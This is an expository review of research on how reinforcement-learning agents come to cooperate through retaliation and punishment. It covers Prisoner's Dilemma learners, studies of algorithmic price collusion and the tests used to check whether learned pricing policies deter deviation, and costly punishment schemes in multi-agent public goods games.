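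*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studies two players that each learn their own strategy and remember one round. It links cooperation to valuing future rewards highly, exploring little and learning slowly, and, as the title indicates, to random fluctuations in the learning process. Bertrand and colleagues report that its players cooperated "most of the time". The players kept moving between several strategies, of which Pavlov was the most common.

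This suggests that cooperation doesn't depend entirely on a shared table. Unlike in the theorems, though, the players don't settle on Pavlov. The fluctuations that lead them out of mutual defection can also lead them out of Pavlov, so they may stop cooperating again. Proving how often they cooperate in the long run would require working out how much time they spend in each strategy, which Bertrand and colleagues leave for future work.

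Bertrand and colleagues cite two earlier papers that identify the equilibria learning could reach. One is by Usui and Ueda, and the other is a 2022 analysis by Meylahn and Janssen of Q-learning with one round of memory in symmetric games with two actions. Bertrand and colleagues also show that learning can lead from a particular starting point to a particular equilibrium, which is much harder to establish.

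### When more exploration helps

Exploration only hindered cooperation in Bertrand and colleagues' experiments, but Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a moderate amount can help in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*. They analyzed separate actor-critic learners, in which one component estimates the value of each action and another adjusts the policy. Each learner receives a bonus for keeping its policy random.

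The bonus makes old preferences fade. Let $z$ be the logarithm of the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting, and let $D$ be how much more cooperating is currently worth. Under the learning rule,

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = D - \lambda z,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of exploration. A learner therefore keeps a strong preference for defection only if defection continues to be worth much more.

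Geng and colleagues applied this to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which any defection ruins the environment. In the good state, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 5. If either player defects, both get nothing until the environment recovers, which happens with probability 0.05 per round. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 40 and defecting once is worth about 16. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because neither player can preserve the environment alone.

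Only about half of the starting policies led to cooperation with weak exploration, but with moderate exploration all of them did, except those in which a player never tries one of its actions. Against a partner that always defects, defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating, so a learner settles where $z = -1/\lambda$. It still cooperates 12 percent of the time at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 34 percent at $\lambda = 1.5$. If both players cooperate that often, they sometimes preserve the environment together, which makes cooperation more valuable and leads them to cooperate more. Very strong exploration weakens the preference for cooperation too, and the players return to acting partly at random.

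This result does not show that learners find threats. The environment punishes defection by itself, so neither player has to learn to punish or decide whether punishing is worthwhile. The players' policies depend only on the state of the environment, not on who defected. The analysis also assumes that value estimates adjust much faster than policies, which removes the fluctuations that Barfuss and Meylahn consider important. The result does show that learners can move away from mutual defection if they keep trying to cooperate and some other mechanism rewards them when both cooperate.

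Random actions may be less useful in games where cooperation takes many steps. Geng and colleagues point out that making single moves more random may not lead agents to try more coherent courses of action, and may even disrupt them. In Gathering, for example, an agent does not offer a truce just by moving at random.

### Why the experiments disagree

The policy-gradient learners failed and the Q-learners succeeded, but they also played very different versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. We can compare these versions by rescaling the payoffs so that mutual defection gives 0 and mutual cooperation gives 1.

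| Game | Lone defector | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Lerer and Peysakhovich, $w = 1.5$ | 1.5 | −2.25 |
| Payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Bertrand and colleagues, $g = 1.8$ | 1.125 | −0.125 |

Cooperating alone lost the policy-gradient learners eighteen times as much payoff as it lost the Q-learners. Neither group of researchers tested its method on the other's payoffs, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results is due to the algorithm.

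Theorem 3.2 helps separate the two explanations, because its conditions don't include the victim's payoff. Given suitable starting values, two Q-learners that share a table and never explore would reach Pavlov even with Lerer and Peysakhovich's payoffs, because neither would ever cooperate while the other defected. A policy-gradient learner chooses its actions at random from the start, so its partner repeatedly exploits it before learning to reciprocate.

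If the Q-learners explore, the victim's payoff also affects whether Pavlov remains a fixed point. Bertrand and colleagues' formula gives a maximum exploration rate of 0.255 in their own game, but only about 0.06 in Lerer and Peysakhovich's game with $w = 1.5$ and a discount factor of 0.95.

A threat requires memory of the last round, but Lerer and Peysakhovich's learners had that memory and still defected. Bertrand and colleagues' players also needed starting values that led them to try cooperation, and an algorithm that let them try it at the same time, with too little exploration to disrupt the result. Learners with different owners, such as the pricing agents of competing firms, may start from different values and try cooperation at different times. The theorems do not cover such learners, and only simulations provide evidence that they would reach Pavlov.

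## Do learned pricing policies really deter deviation?

Economists have simulated such firms for years. Each pricing agent keeps its own table, learns only from its own profits, and sees its rival's last price. The agents tend to settle on high prices, and an agent that cuts its price for one period usually loses money by doing so. Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to deterrence, because a deviating agent may have better options than cutting its price once and returning to its old policy.

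### A dilemma among sellers

Two firms that sell similar products both earn more if both charge a high price, but each can win customers by undercutting the other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a standard model of this situation. Each unit costs 1 to produce, and buyers choose between the two products and buying nothing. If the firms charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, firm $i$ sells

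$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

and earns $(p_i-1)\,q_i$. In the equilibrium of a single round, both firms charge about 1.473, the Nash price. Their joint profit is highest if both charge about 1.925, the monopoly price. The table gives your profit first and your rival's second.

| | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| **You charge 1.925** | 0.338, 0.338 | 0.118, 0.368 |
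| **You charge 1.473** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. The firms can also choose prices in between, and the best reply to a rival charging 1.925 is about 1.66, which earns 0.412. Grim trigger deters that undercut if the discount factor is at least $(0.412-0.338)/(0.412-0.223)$, or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues used 0.95 in their main experiments, well above the level at which threats could work.

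Cooperation between the firms hurts their customers, who are not players in the game. Moving from the Nash price to the monopoly price reduces the share of potential buyers who buy one of the products from 94 percent to 73 percent. Buyers lose 0.39 per period, by the usual measure of consumer surplus for this demand function, while the two firms together gain only 0.23. Training the agents on the sum of their rewards, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did, would therefore produce a cartel.

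Each agent in the simulations chooses among 15 prices, from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price. Its state is the pair of prices from the previous period, which gives 225 states and 3,375 Q-values. An agent can therefore respond to a price cut in the next period, but its state doesn't include prices from before the previous period.

### One forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues started each agent's table with the profits it would earn against a rival that chose prices at random. Both agents explored heavily at first and gradually less. A session ended when neither agent had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods, which typically took several hundred thousand periods or more.

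Calvano and colleagues measured how far the agents' profits had risen from the Nash level toward the monopoly level:

$$\text{profit gain} = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{Nash profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{Nash profit}}.$$

Across all the learning and exploration rates tested, the average gain was between 70 and 90 percent. In the experiment examined most closely, which had 1,000 sessions, it was 85 percent.

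The agents earned much less when threats could not work. With a discount factor of 0.35, their profit gain was only 16 percent, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the price grid, which doesn't contain the exact Nash price. Agents without memory also priced almost competitively. High prices therefore seemed to depend on the agents' ability to retaliate and on how much they valued future profits.

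Calvano and colleagues then tested the learned policies directly by holding them fixed and forcing one agent to undercut for a single period, at the price that would earn it the most in that period. The rival followed its learned policy throughout, and the agent that had undercut returned to its own in the next period.

When one agent undercut the other, the rival usually cut its own price, and both gradually returned to their earlier prices, in most cases within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price to about 1.54. In more than 95 percent of cases, the undercutting agent earned less discounted profit than if it had kept its price high. Calvano and colleagues also tried every smaller and larger price cut, and almost none raised the agent's discounted profit.

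They also noticed that after a small forced price cut, both agents cut their prices further before raising them again. They argued that punishment would explain the further cuts, but a system's drift back to its resting point would not.

In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) found similar behavior when firms take turns setting prices. Each firm keeps its price for two periods, so a firm knows its rival's current price when it sets its own. Q-learning agents could learn collusive equilibria when there were few possible prices, but with more prices they increasingly learned cycles, in which prices slowly fall and then jump back up. Average prices stayed above the competitive level, but firms in such a cycle repeatedly undercut each other, so a price cut followed by a recovery need not be a punishment.

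### The same curve without deterrence

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, saw no immediate reason for alarm in these results. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, they showed that policies can pass the forced-deviation test without being equilibria or punishment schemes. The rival responds to the forced undercut by lowering its own price, and both prices then recover. The undercut is unprofitable, but some other deviation would be profitable.

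An invented game shows how this can happen. Two sellers can each charge a high, medium or low price. Each earns 3 if both charge the high price and 0 if both charge the low price. A seller that charges the medium price earns 5 if its rival's price is high and 2 if its rival's price is low. Both sellers follow the same policy. Each charges the high price if both prices were high last time or if its own price was low last time, and otherwise charges the low price.

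| Period | Seller's profit after one forced cut | Seller's profit from always charging the medium price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, cooperating forever is worth 60 and the forced cut is worth 59.2, so punishment would appear to deter undercutting under this test. But a seller that always charges the medium price gets 70.8, because its rival alternates between the high and low prices. The forced cut is less profitable than cooperating mainly because the seller then returns to its own policy, under which it charges the low price in period 2 and earns nothing.

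Trained agents may have the same problem. In Calvano and colleagues' sessions, the agent that undercut its rival also charged a low price in the next period, on average just above the rival's. Part of its loss may therefore come from its own policy rather than from the rival's response.

Den Boer and colleagues concluded that a systematic test would have to check every possible deviation. They checked them all for a game with two prices, where an agent with one period of memory has only $2^4 = 16$ policies. With 15 prices, the agent has $15^{225}$ possible policies, a number with 265 digits.

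The version of *Artificial Collusion* in *Management Science* also questions whether these agents would form cartels in practice. It finds that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective, and points out that the simulations commit both firms to the same algorithm.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) defended their interpretation against a different criticism in *Algorithmic collusion*. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had found that some Q-learners charge high prices even if they have no memory or give no weight to future profits. No threat can support those prices, so the agents must have failed to learn that undercutting would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues call this spurious collusion, as distinct from genuine collusion, in which agents keep prices high because undercutting would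 bring retaliation.

They traced the difference to how the agents explore. Asker and colleagues set every initial Q-value far too high, so when an agent tried a price, its estimate for that price fell and it switched to another. The switching stopped once the agent's estimates matched its profits, and by then it could have settled on a price without learning that a lower one would earn more. Calvano and colleagues' own agents started from neutral values and tried prices at random.

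Calvano and colleagues compared the two methods using identical products that cost 1 to make and for which buyers would pay up to 2. Agents without memory that explored at random almost always learned to charge 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Agents that started from high Q-values settled on much higher prices. With one period of memory, the randomly exploring agents priced competitively when they were impatient and earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit when they were patient enough. The agents with high initial Q-values charged high prices even when they gave future profit little weight.

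This is good evidence that random exploration can avoid one kind of mistake, but it doesn't answer den Boer and colleagues, whom the 2023 paper does not cite. Patient agents with memory may learn to punish the deviations they happened to try during training and still leave a more profitable one unpunished. The paper's evidence of punishment again comes from forced deviations, the test that den Boer and colleagues questioned.

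### Comparing trained policies with random ones

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, by Kauê Lopes de Moraes and Rodrigo De Losso, returns to the original 15-price game. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners for 2 million periods each, then froze their policies and examined them. The average price was about 1.775, two-thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. If both firms charged exactly this price, their profit gain would be about 86 percent, close to what Calvano and colleagues had found.

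The forced-deviation test also gave the same results. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006, and the undercut did not pay off in 92 percent of pairs.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test on pairs of random Q-tables to see how much the return of prices proves. With two fixed policies and 225 states, the prices must eventually repeat, so even random policies end in a fixed pair of prices or a cycle.

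| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Prices return after a forced cut | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods until they return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Average number of separate end points or cycles | 1.13 | 3.39 |

Prices recover 70 percent of the time even under random policies, which have learned nothing. Recovery is therefore weak evidence of a punishment scheme, though training clearly makes recovery faster and more reliable.

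The further price cuts that Calvano and colleagues noticed are also weaker evidence than they seemed. A table of separate entries has no built-in tendency to move smoothly from one price to the next. An agent that picked its next price at random would cut a price of 1.78 more often than not, since nine of the 15 prices are lower. But trained rivals cut their prices in nearly every pair, which is too often for chance to explain.

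In nine out of ten trained pairs, all 225 states led back to the same prices. The agents also responded to a price increase much as they did to a price cut. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 960 pairs, and both agents then returned to their previous prices. Epivent and Lambin had already found price wars after price increases. Calvano and colleagues called this puzzling in 2023, but noted that grim trigger also punishes increases.

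Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take these findings as evidence against a punishment scheme. The findings do show that the agents respond to any departure from their usual prices, up or down. But a policy can respond this way and still deter cheating, as another learned pricing rule does.

### A learned rule that does deter

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, used a Q-learning agent trained in a simpler market. Two firms with no production costs choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Each of 60 buyers buys one unit from the cheaper firm if its price is at most 4. If the prices are equal, the firms share the buyers.

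The agent learned a version of Pavlov. It charges 4 if both firms charged 4 or both charged 1 last time. Otherwise, it charges 1.

If both firms charge 4, each earns 120 per period. The best undercut is 3, which earns 180 at once but leads to a period in which both firms charge 1 and earn 30. After that, they return to 4. The undercut doesn't pay if

$$120 + 120\delta \;\ge\; 180 + 30\delta, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{2}{3}.$$

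The threat is also credible. While its rival charges 1, a firm cannot earn more by charging anything other than 1, and doing so would prolong the punishment. A patient enough firm facing this rule therefore cannot do better than to keep charging 4.

This rule would look suspicious in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's first tests, because every pair of prices leads back to 4 within two periods and the rule punishes a rival for raising its price to 5 just as it does for cutting it to 3. A rule can therefore still deter deviation when prices always return to the same point and it responds to price increases.

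Two of their other tests are open to similar objections. In the first, they matched each trained agent with a grim-trigger opponent that started by cooperating, and 77 percent of the agents undercut it within four periods and caused a permanent price war. But an agent that punishes every departure from its own pair's usual prices would also cut its price against a stranger that charged a different price. In the second, they paired agents from different training runs, and the average price fell most of the way to the Nash price. This shows that each policy suits only the partner it was trained with, but it could still deter that partner from deviating.

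Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also checked whether a table with 225 states can represent a punishment rule by writing two such rules by hand. Under the first, an agent charges the Nash price whenever its rival's last price was too low, and cooperates again once the rival does. Under the second, the agent punishes forever, and its own last price records that it is punishing. Both rules worked as intended, so the size of the table doesn't prevent agents from punishing. The test doesn't show how easily Q-learning could find such rules.

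### The most profitable deviation

Whether the agents deter cheating depends on the most that an agent could gain by cheating. If the rival's policy is fixed, the cheating agent faces a single-agent problem with 225 states, and dynamic programming can solve it exactly without checking all $15^{225}$ policies. It computes the value of each state from the current profit and the value of the next state, assuming that the agent chooses optimally from then on.

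Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed the best plan for each of the 2,048 agents. It earned 17.5 percent more discounted profit on average than the agent's learned policy, with a median gain of 16.2 percent. Only 124 agents were playing a best response, and only one pair was in equilibrium, with both agents doing so. Yet the one-period undercut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs.

The gain is surprisingly large. If both firms charged 1.775 and the rival never reacted, permanent undercutting would raise a firm's profit by only about 10 percent. The comparison is rough, because some pairs charged unequal prices or went through cycles. Still, it suggests that a firm that cheats optimally often avoids punishment and also exploits how its rival reacts, for example by steering the rival toward prices that leave the cheating firm with more customers.

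This seems incompatible with an earlier result from Calvano and colleagues. In about half the sessions of their main experiment, both agents played best responses on the path of play, and the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2 percent. They concluded that even a very smart opponent could hardly exploit the agents once they had finished learning.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that in this calculation the cheat chose only one price freely and then returned to its learned policy. The 2020 paper's description is ambiguous. It refers to best responses to the rival's policy, which would allow the cheat any plan. But it also describes the values as coming from a system of linear equations, and the equations are linear only if the cheat's later choices are fixed in advance.

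Even if the calculation allowed any plan, 0.2 percent could be the loss from choosing one wrong price and acting optimally afterwards. At a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that repeated the mistake in every period would lose 20 times as much, or 4 percent. That is closer to the newer result but still well below it, and it would not explain the sessions that Calvano and colleagues counted as equilibria.

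Differences in training account for some of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso normally stopped training after 2 million periods and reset the prices every 10,000 periods. When they retrained five pairs under Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, without resets, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 percent, though five pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Running the same dynamic program on policies from the original code, which is public, would show which explanation is right.

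Their account of why the agents miss these gains is plausible. As exploration fades, the agents visit fewer states, and their Q-values elsewhere stay at their initial levels or depend on a few old observations. To discover a profitable plan, an agent would have to try a sequence of unusual prices, but it has almost stopped experimenting by the time its rival's behavior has settled. If they are right, the agents keep prices high because they never find the plan that would beat their rival, although their responses do make simpler price cuts unprofitable.

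### Punishment in neural networks

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied the same market with a more modern method, soft actor-critic. Geng and colleagues also analyzed actor-critic learners, but Frick's agents use neural networks and choose prices from a continuous range. When an agent learns about one price, its estimates for similar prices change too, so it learns faster than an agent that updates a table one entry at a time. Each agent maximizes average rather than discounted profit.

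Frick ran 100 pairs for 50,000 periods, compared with about a million periods in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. The shorter run partly answers the objection that learning takes too long, although 50,000 hourly price changes would still take almost six years. The average profit gain was about 30 percent.

He then forced one agent at a time to undercut for a single period. The undercut was unprofitable in 36 percent of these tests. His abstract gives this figure as 36 percent of simulations, but he tested each agent separately. A pair can be in equilibrium only if neither agent gains from undercutting, so the share of pairs that meet this condition may be lower.

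In every run that passed, the rival cut its price and then raised it again. This is not very surprising, because Frick included only runs in which the undercut didn't raise overall profit. The undercut is by design the most profitable price for that one period, so it can fail to raise overall profit only if later profits fall, and a price cut by the rival is the obvious cause.

In about 20 percent of the simulations with profitable deviations, the rival punished the deviation too mildly to remove the gain, and further training did not make the punishment stronger. An observer who saw only the price curves could have mistaken these runs for successful deterrence.

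Frick reports that profitable deviations usually gained only hundredths of a percent, but he averaged the gain over 100 periods, and the undercut lasted for only one. An average that small doesn't mean that the agents nearly deterred deviation, because it can occur even if the rival never reacts. If both firms charged a constant price that gave them a 30 percent profit gain, the best undercut would raise a firm's profit by about 0.9 percent in one period, or 0.009 percent averaged over 100 periods.

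The share of unprofitable undercuts is hard to interpret for a similar reason. It was 41 percent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash price. Undercutting gains almost nothing near that price, so a slight response from the rival is enough to make it unprofitable. The share fell to 29 percent after 30,000 periods and rose to 36 percent by the end, when some agents had learned to keep prices high by punishing undercutting.

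Frick's most interesting evidence of punishment comes from one pair of agents. After a small deviation, the two agents gradually returned to a high price. After a large one, they moved to a second resting point near the Nash price and stayed there. Unlike most of the Q-learning pairs, these agents did not always return to the same prices, so a large enough price cut had a lasting cost. He says other pairs were similar, with either one or two resting points.

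He also tried proximal policy optimization, the standard method that Morri and colleagues used for their learning partners. It produced the highest profits and reached them fastest, with profit gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 periods. But the agents charged high prices unconditionally and did not punish undercutting, so they did not deter it.

### Do the two 2026 studies conflict?

The studies used different agents, and only one of them calculated the best possible deviation.

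| | Calvano and colleagues (2020) | *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* | Frick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Q-tables, 15 prices | Q-tables, 15 prices | Neural networks, continuous prices |
| Training periods | About 1 million | 2 million | 50,000 |
| Average profit gain | 85% | About 86%, estimated from the average price | About 30% |
| One-period undercut doesn't pay | Over 95% of cases | 92% of pairs | 36% of tests |
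| Average gain from the best plan | Unclear from the description | 17.5% | Not calculated |

The results are compatible because a rival can make a single price cut unprofitable and still be exploitable by a longer plan, as most of the Q-learning agents were. When Frick repeated the undercut for five periods, 83 percent of the deviations that had failed before still failed. He also tried other prices and found that, on average, none did better than the original undercut. But a deviating agent that adapts its price to the rival's reactions could do better than either, so his claim that the successful pairs charge "mutual best responses" goes beyond what he tested.

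The Q-learning agents did much better than the neural networks on the test that both studies used, so Frick's work doesn't show that more advanced agents have solved the problem that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's result also doesn't show that neural networks can't learn to deter cheating. Because Frick's agents set continuous prices, there is no table of 225 states to solve exactly, but a researcher could freeze one of the agents and train a new one to earn as much as possible against it. If the new agent found no profitable way to cheat, that would be much better evidence of deterrence than a price curve, although the search might still miss one.

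Data from real markets can't settle the question either. Frick reports that a study of German petrol stations found that margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors both adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change much when only one did. The result is consistent with learned punishment, but also with two algorithms that never learn to undercut each other profitably.

### People facing an effective threat

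Normann and colleagues tested their learned Pavlov rule with 300 participants, each representing a firm in the simple market with prices from 0 to 5. After every period, the game continued with probability 0.95, well above the 2/3 needed for the threat to work. Participants first practiced against the algorithm. Those who could use the algorithm also learned how much firms had earned with and without it in an earlier experiment.

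One group set all prices themselves. A second group could let the algorithm set their prices for a whole game, and a third could ask it for recommendations but didn't have to follow them. Each participant played five games, with a new opponent drawn for each. The table shows the average market price, which is the lower of the two firms' prices.

| | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 |
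| Algorithm sets prices | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Algorithm recommends prices | 2.09 | 2.22 |

When both firms let the algorithm set their prices, they charged 4 throughout. But after the first game, both firms used it in only about a quarter of the markets. In about half, only one firm did, and the human players often undercut the algorithm even though this lowered their own profits. By the fifth game, prices were highest in the group that had no algorithm.

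How the rule forgives may have made this worse. Suppose a participant undercuts the algorithm by charging 3 and then tries to restore cooperation by going back to 4. The algorithm charges 1 in that period, and since the two prices differ, it charges 1 again in the next. Cooperation resumes only after both firms have charged 1 in the same period. An agent trained against copies of itself does this automatically, but a person has to work out that they must charge 1 before the price can return to 4.

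## What changes when punishing costs the punisher, or many agents play?

Most of the agents described so far punish by withdrawing cooperation, and in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma the punisher gives up nothing extra by doing so. In some games, agents can also punish with a separate action, such as firing the beam in Gathering or imposing a fine. This can hurt one chosen player, but the punisher may have to give up time or reward.

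In larger groups both methods run into trouble. Withdrawing cooperation hurts everyone, and each player would rather leave a costly punishment to somebody else.

### A public good with five players

In a public goods game, each player decides whether to contribute to a common fund. Tang and colleagues use a five-player version in which a contribution costs 1. The game triples the fund and divides it equally among all five, whether they contributed or not.

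| | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | 2 | |
| One player free-rides | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Two players free-ride | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Nobody contributes | | 0 |

Each contribution returns 0.6 to every player, including the one who made it. A free-rider therefore gains 0.4 and reduces every other player's payoff by 0.6.

If the other four respond by contributing nothing for one round, the free-rider gets 0 instead of 2, which deters any player with a discount factor of at least 0.2. But the other four also lose 2 each, so four-fifths of the damage falls on players who had contributed.

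If only one player withdraws, it gains 0.4, while the free-rider and the three remaining contributors each lose 0.6. The others may mistake it for a second free-rider and withdraw too, much as two amTFT agents can keep retaliating against each other after a single mistake. This confusion was less likely in Eccles and colleagues' groups of five, because all four imitators matched the same innovator.

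One player's withdrawal also punishes a free-rider less as the group grows. With 100 players and the same tripling, a contribution returns only 0.03 to each player. A free-rider gains 0.97 by not contributing, and 33 others would have to withdraw for a round to cancel that gain.

### Who pays for the fine?

Any player can now pay 0.7 to fine another player 0.7, the amounts Tang and colleagues chose for this game. One fine outweighs the free-rider's gain of 0.4 and leaves the other contributors unharmed. The group loses 1.4 in total, compared with 10 when everyone withdraws for a round.

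One player gives up reward to punish, but all the contributors benefit. If the fine persuades the free-rider to contribute from then on, each of the other four gains 0.6 per round. The punisher recovers the 0.7 it gave up within two rounds, so it should punish if nobody else will. But it would do better if another player punished instead. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which players who contribute to the public good free-ride on those who enforce contributions. If all four wait for someone else to punish, the threat disappears. The problem doesn't arise with two players, because only the victim can punish.

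One answer is to punish players who don't punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, point out that this can go on forever, because someone must then punish those who don't punish the non-punishers. Another answer is to make punishing profitable, which two research groups have tried with learning agents.

### Fines paid to the punisher

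In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021), the punisher keeps the fine. At each step, the simulation pairs the agents at random. Each agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and at the same time chooses whether to penalize cooperation, defection or neither. If the partner takes the penalized action, the fine passes from the partner to the punisher, but the punisher loses nothing by guessing wrong.

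The agents were Q-learners with separate tables. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with a fine of 2, they settled on mutual cooperation after about 500 steps. Schmid and colleagues then tested public goods games with 32, 64 and 128 agents. More than 90 percent of the agents cooperated when fines were available, while cooperation without fines was low and unstable.

The most detailed analysis covers the game with 64 agents and a fine of 160. Agents fined many defectors early in training, but these fines became rare as defection declined. About 50 of the 64 agents still chose to cooperate and penalize defection at every step, so the threat remained even though agents rarely carried it out.

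Fines for cooperation, however, never disappeared. About ten agents penalized cooperation while cooperating themselves, and about four penalized it while defecting. With some 60 agents cooperating, an agent would collect about 152 per step on average by penalizing cooperation, compared with about 10 by penalizing defection. If every agent had learned to penalize cooperation, the fines would have made defection attractive again.

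Schmid and colleagues found such a cycle when they analyzed the two-player game, and suggest that learning settled on cooperation because the agents gradually stopped exploring. The fine was also far larger than the game's own rewards, since defecting gained an agent only 0.97. The experiment shows that learners will punish if doing so increases their reward, but they may then punish whoever brings them the most reward.

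### A reward for punishing defectors

Dasgupta and Musolesi rewarded punishers only when they punished a defector. In their main experiments, five agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. Depending on the population, after each round the two partners could punish each other (direct punishment), randomly chosen outsiders could punish them (third-party punishment), or both.

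Each agent also had a public reputation. Cooperating raised it by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1. Punishing a defector raised it by 2, while punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3, which Dasgupta and Musolesi call unjust punishment. In some populations, agents could use reputations to choose their partner for the next ten rounds, so an agent with a good reputation might play more often.

Punishing cost the punisher 10 and the target 3. Dasgupta and Musolesi compared two rewards for punishing a defector:

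| Reward for punishing a defector | Punisher's net result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −3 | Agents did not learn to punish, and cooperation failed |
| 12 | +2 | Cooperation emerged with every combination of mechanisms |

Here, a good reputation did not make up for what agents lost by punishing, even when they could choose their partners. Many theories of human cooperation predict that it can.

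The design probably made the second-order problem harder to solve. A directly punished agent did not observe the punishment when it next chose whether to cooperate. It could change its behavior only through later training, and by then it might be playing with a different agent. Much of the benefit of a costly punishment would then go to agents other than the punisher.

An outside institution would have to supply the reward of 12, because the defector loses only 3. Even with that reward, punishing a defector lowers the players' combined reward by 1, while punishing a cooperator lowers it by 13.

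Because of these costs, populations with both kinds of punishment earned the least in total, even though they cooperated most and learned fastest. They had twice as many opportunities to punish and never stopped punishing cooperators. Populations with third-party punishment alone had the same problem to a lesser degree. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors became rare before all the agents had learned to punish only them.

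Direct punishment with partner selection produced the highest total reward. Agents in these populations punished many cooperators at first, but began to distinguish them from defectors after about 140 episodes. Cooperation rose sharply around episode 350, and by episode 475 punishment had fallen to the lowest level of any combination. About 10 percent of the agents still defected.

Without partner selection, populations using direct punishment later went through small cycles. Defection became rarer, agents punished less, and some free-riding returned until punishment increased again. Unlike a player who understood the threat without seeing it carried out, these learners may have needed occasional punishments to keep their estimates of how much reward punishment would take from them up to date.

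Dasgupta and Musolesi repeated the partner-selection experiments with populations of up to 30 agents and found broadly similar behavior. They tested only two rewards, one on each side of the point where punishing breaks even, so the experiments don't show how a much smaller net cost would affect the result.

### Punishment as a built-in rule

Tang and colleagues objected that punishing rarely benefits the punisher in reality. In their method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), punishing reduces the punisher's own reward. An APC agent learns how to act in the game, but a separate rule determines whom it punishes, how often and how severely. Because the agent can't decline to punish, it avoids the second-order problem.

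The agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would most reduce its own reward. The network assigns a probability to each action, and a higher probability means a worse defection. If there are $|A|$ possible actions, any action with a probability above $1/|A|$ counts as a defection.

The severity of the punishment is the action's probability divided by the highest probability of any action. The punisher's cost and the target's fine are both proportional to it. In a public goods game with partial contributions, the severity was 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 for contributing 0.1, 0.70 for contributing 0.2 and 0 for contributing fully.

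To decide how often to punish, the agent divides time into windows and checks whether the other agent's defections have declined. A window counts as ineffective if defections are no rarer than in the previous window, or if they remain close to their earlier average. If defections are already very rare, the window counts as effective. In window $m$, the agent punishes a defection with probability

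$$p_m = 1 - \frac{\text{number of ineffective windows so far}}{m-1}.$$

The probability starts at 1, and the first two windows, numbered 0 and 1, count as effective by default. Against a player who always defects, every later window is ineffective, so the probability falls to 1/2 in window 3 and 1/10 in window 11.

This saves the punisher money, but it also rewards players that persist in free-riding. In the five-player game, four APC agents together fine a free-rider 2.8, while free-riding gains it 0.4. Free-riding becomes profitable once each agent punishes less than one time in seven, which happens from window 9 onward. If the others keep contributing, a free-rider that doesn't discount future rewards recovers its early losses after 45 windows. A player that foresaw how the rule works could therefore keep free-riding until punishment became rare.

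### What the proof and experiments establish

Tang and colleagues state that APC agents converge to mutual cooperation in the repeated public goods game. In their proof, contributing costs $e$ and returns $er/n$ to the contributor, where $r$ is the multiplier and $n$ the number of players. A free-rider pays a fine of $f$ to each of the other $n-1$ players' punishments. Learning therefore increases the probability of contributing when

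$$\frac{er}{n} - e + (n-1)f > 0.$$

With five players and a multiplier of 3, the fine must exceed 0.1. The cost of punishing does not affect this threshold because an agent incurs it for the other players' defections, whether or not it contributes itself.

The proof assumes that all other agents punish every defection in full, so it does not cover the adaptive probability. It also predicts that the cost of punishing does not matter, but in the experiments it sometimes mattered. With a fine of 0.2, agents cooperated fully only if punishing cost at most 0.4. With fines of 0.3 or more, they cooperated fully at every cost tested, up to 1.4. Tang and colleagues suggest that high costs interfere with learning when the fine is small.

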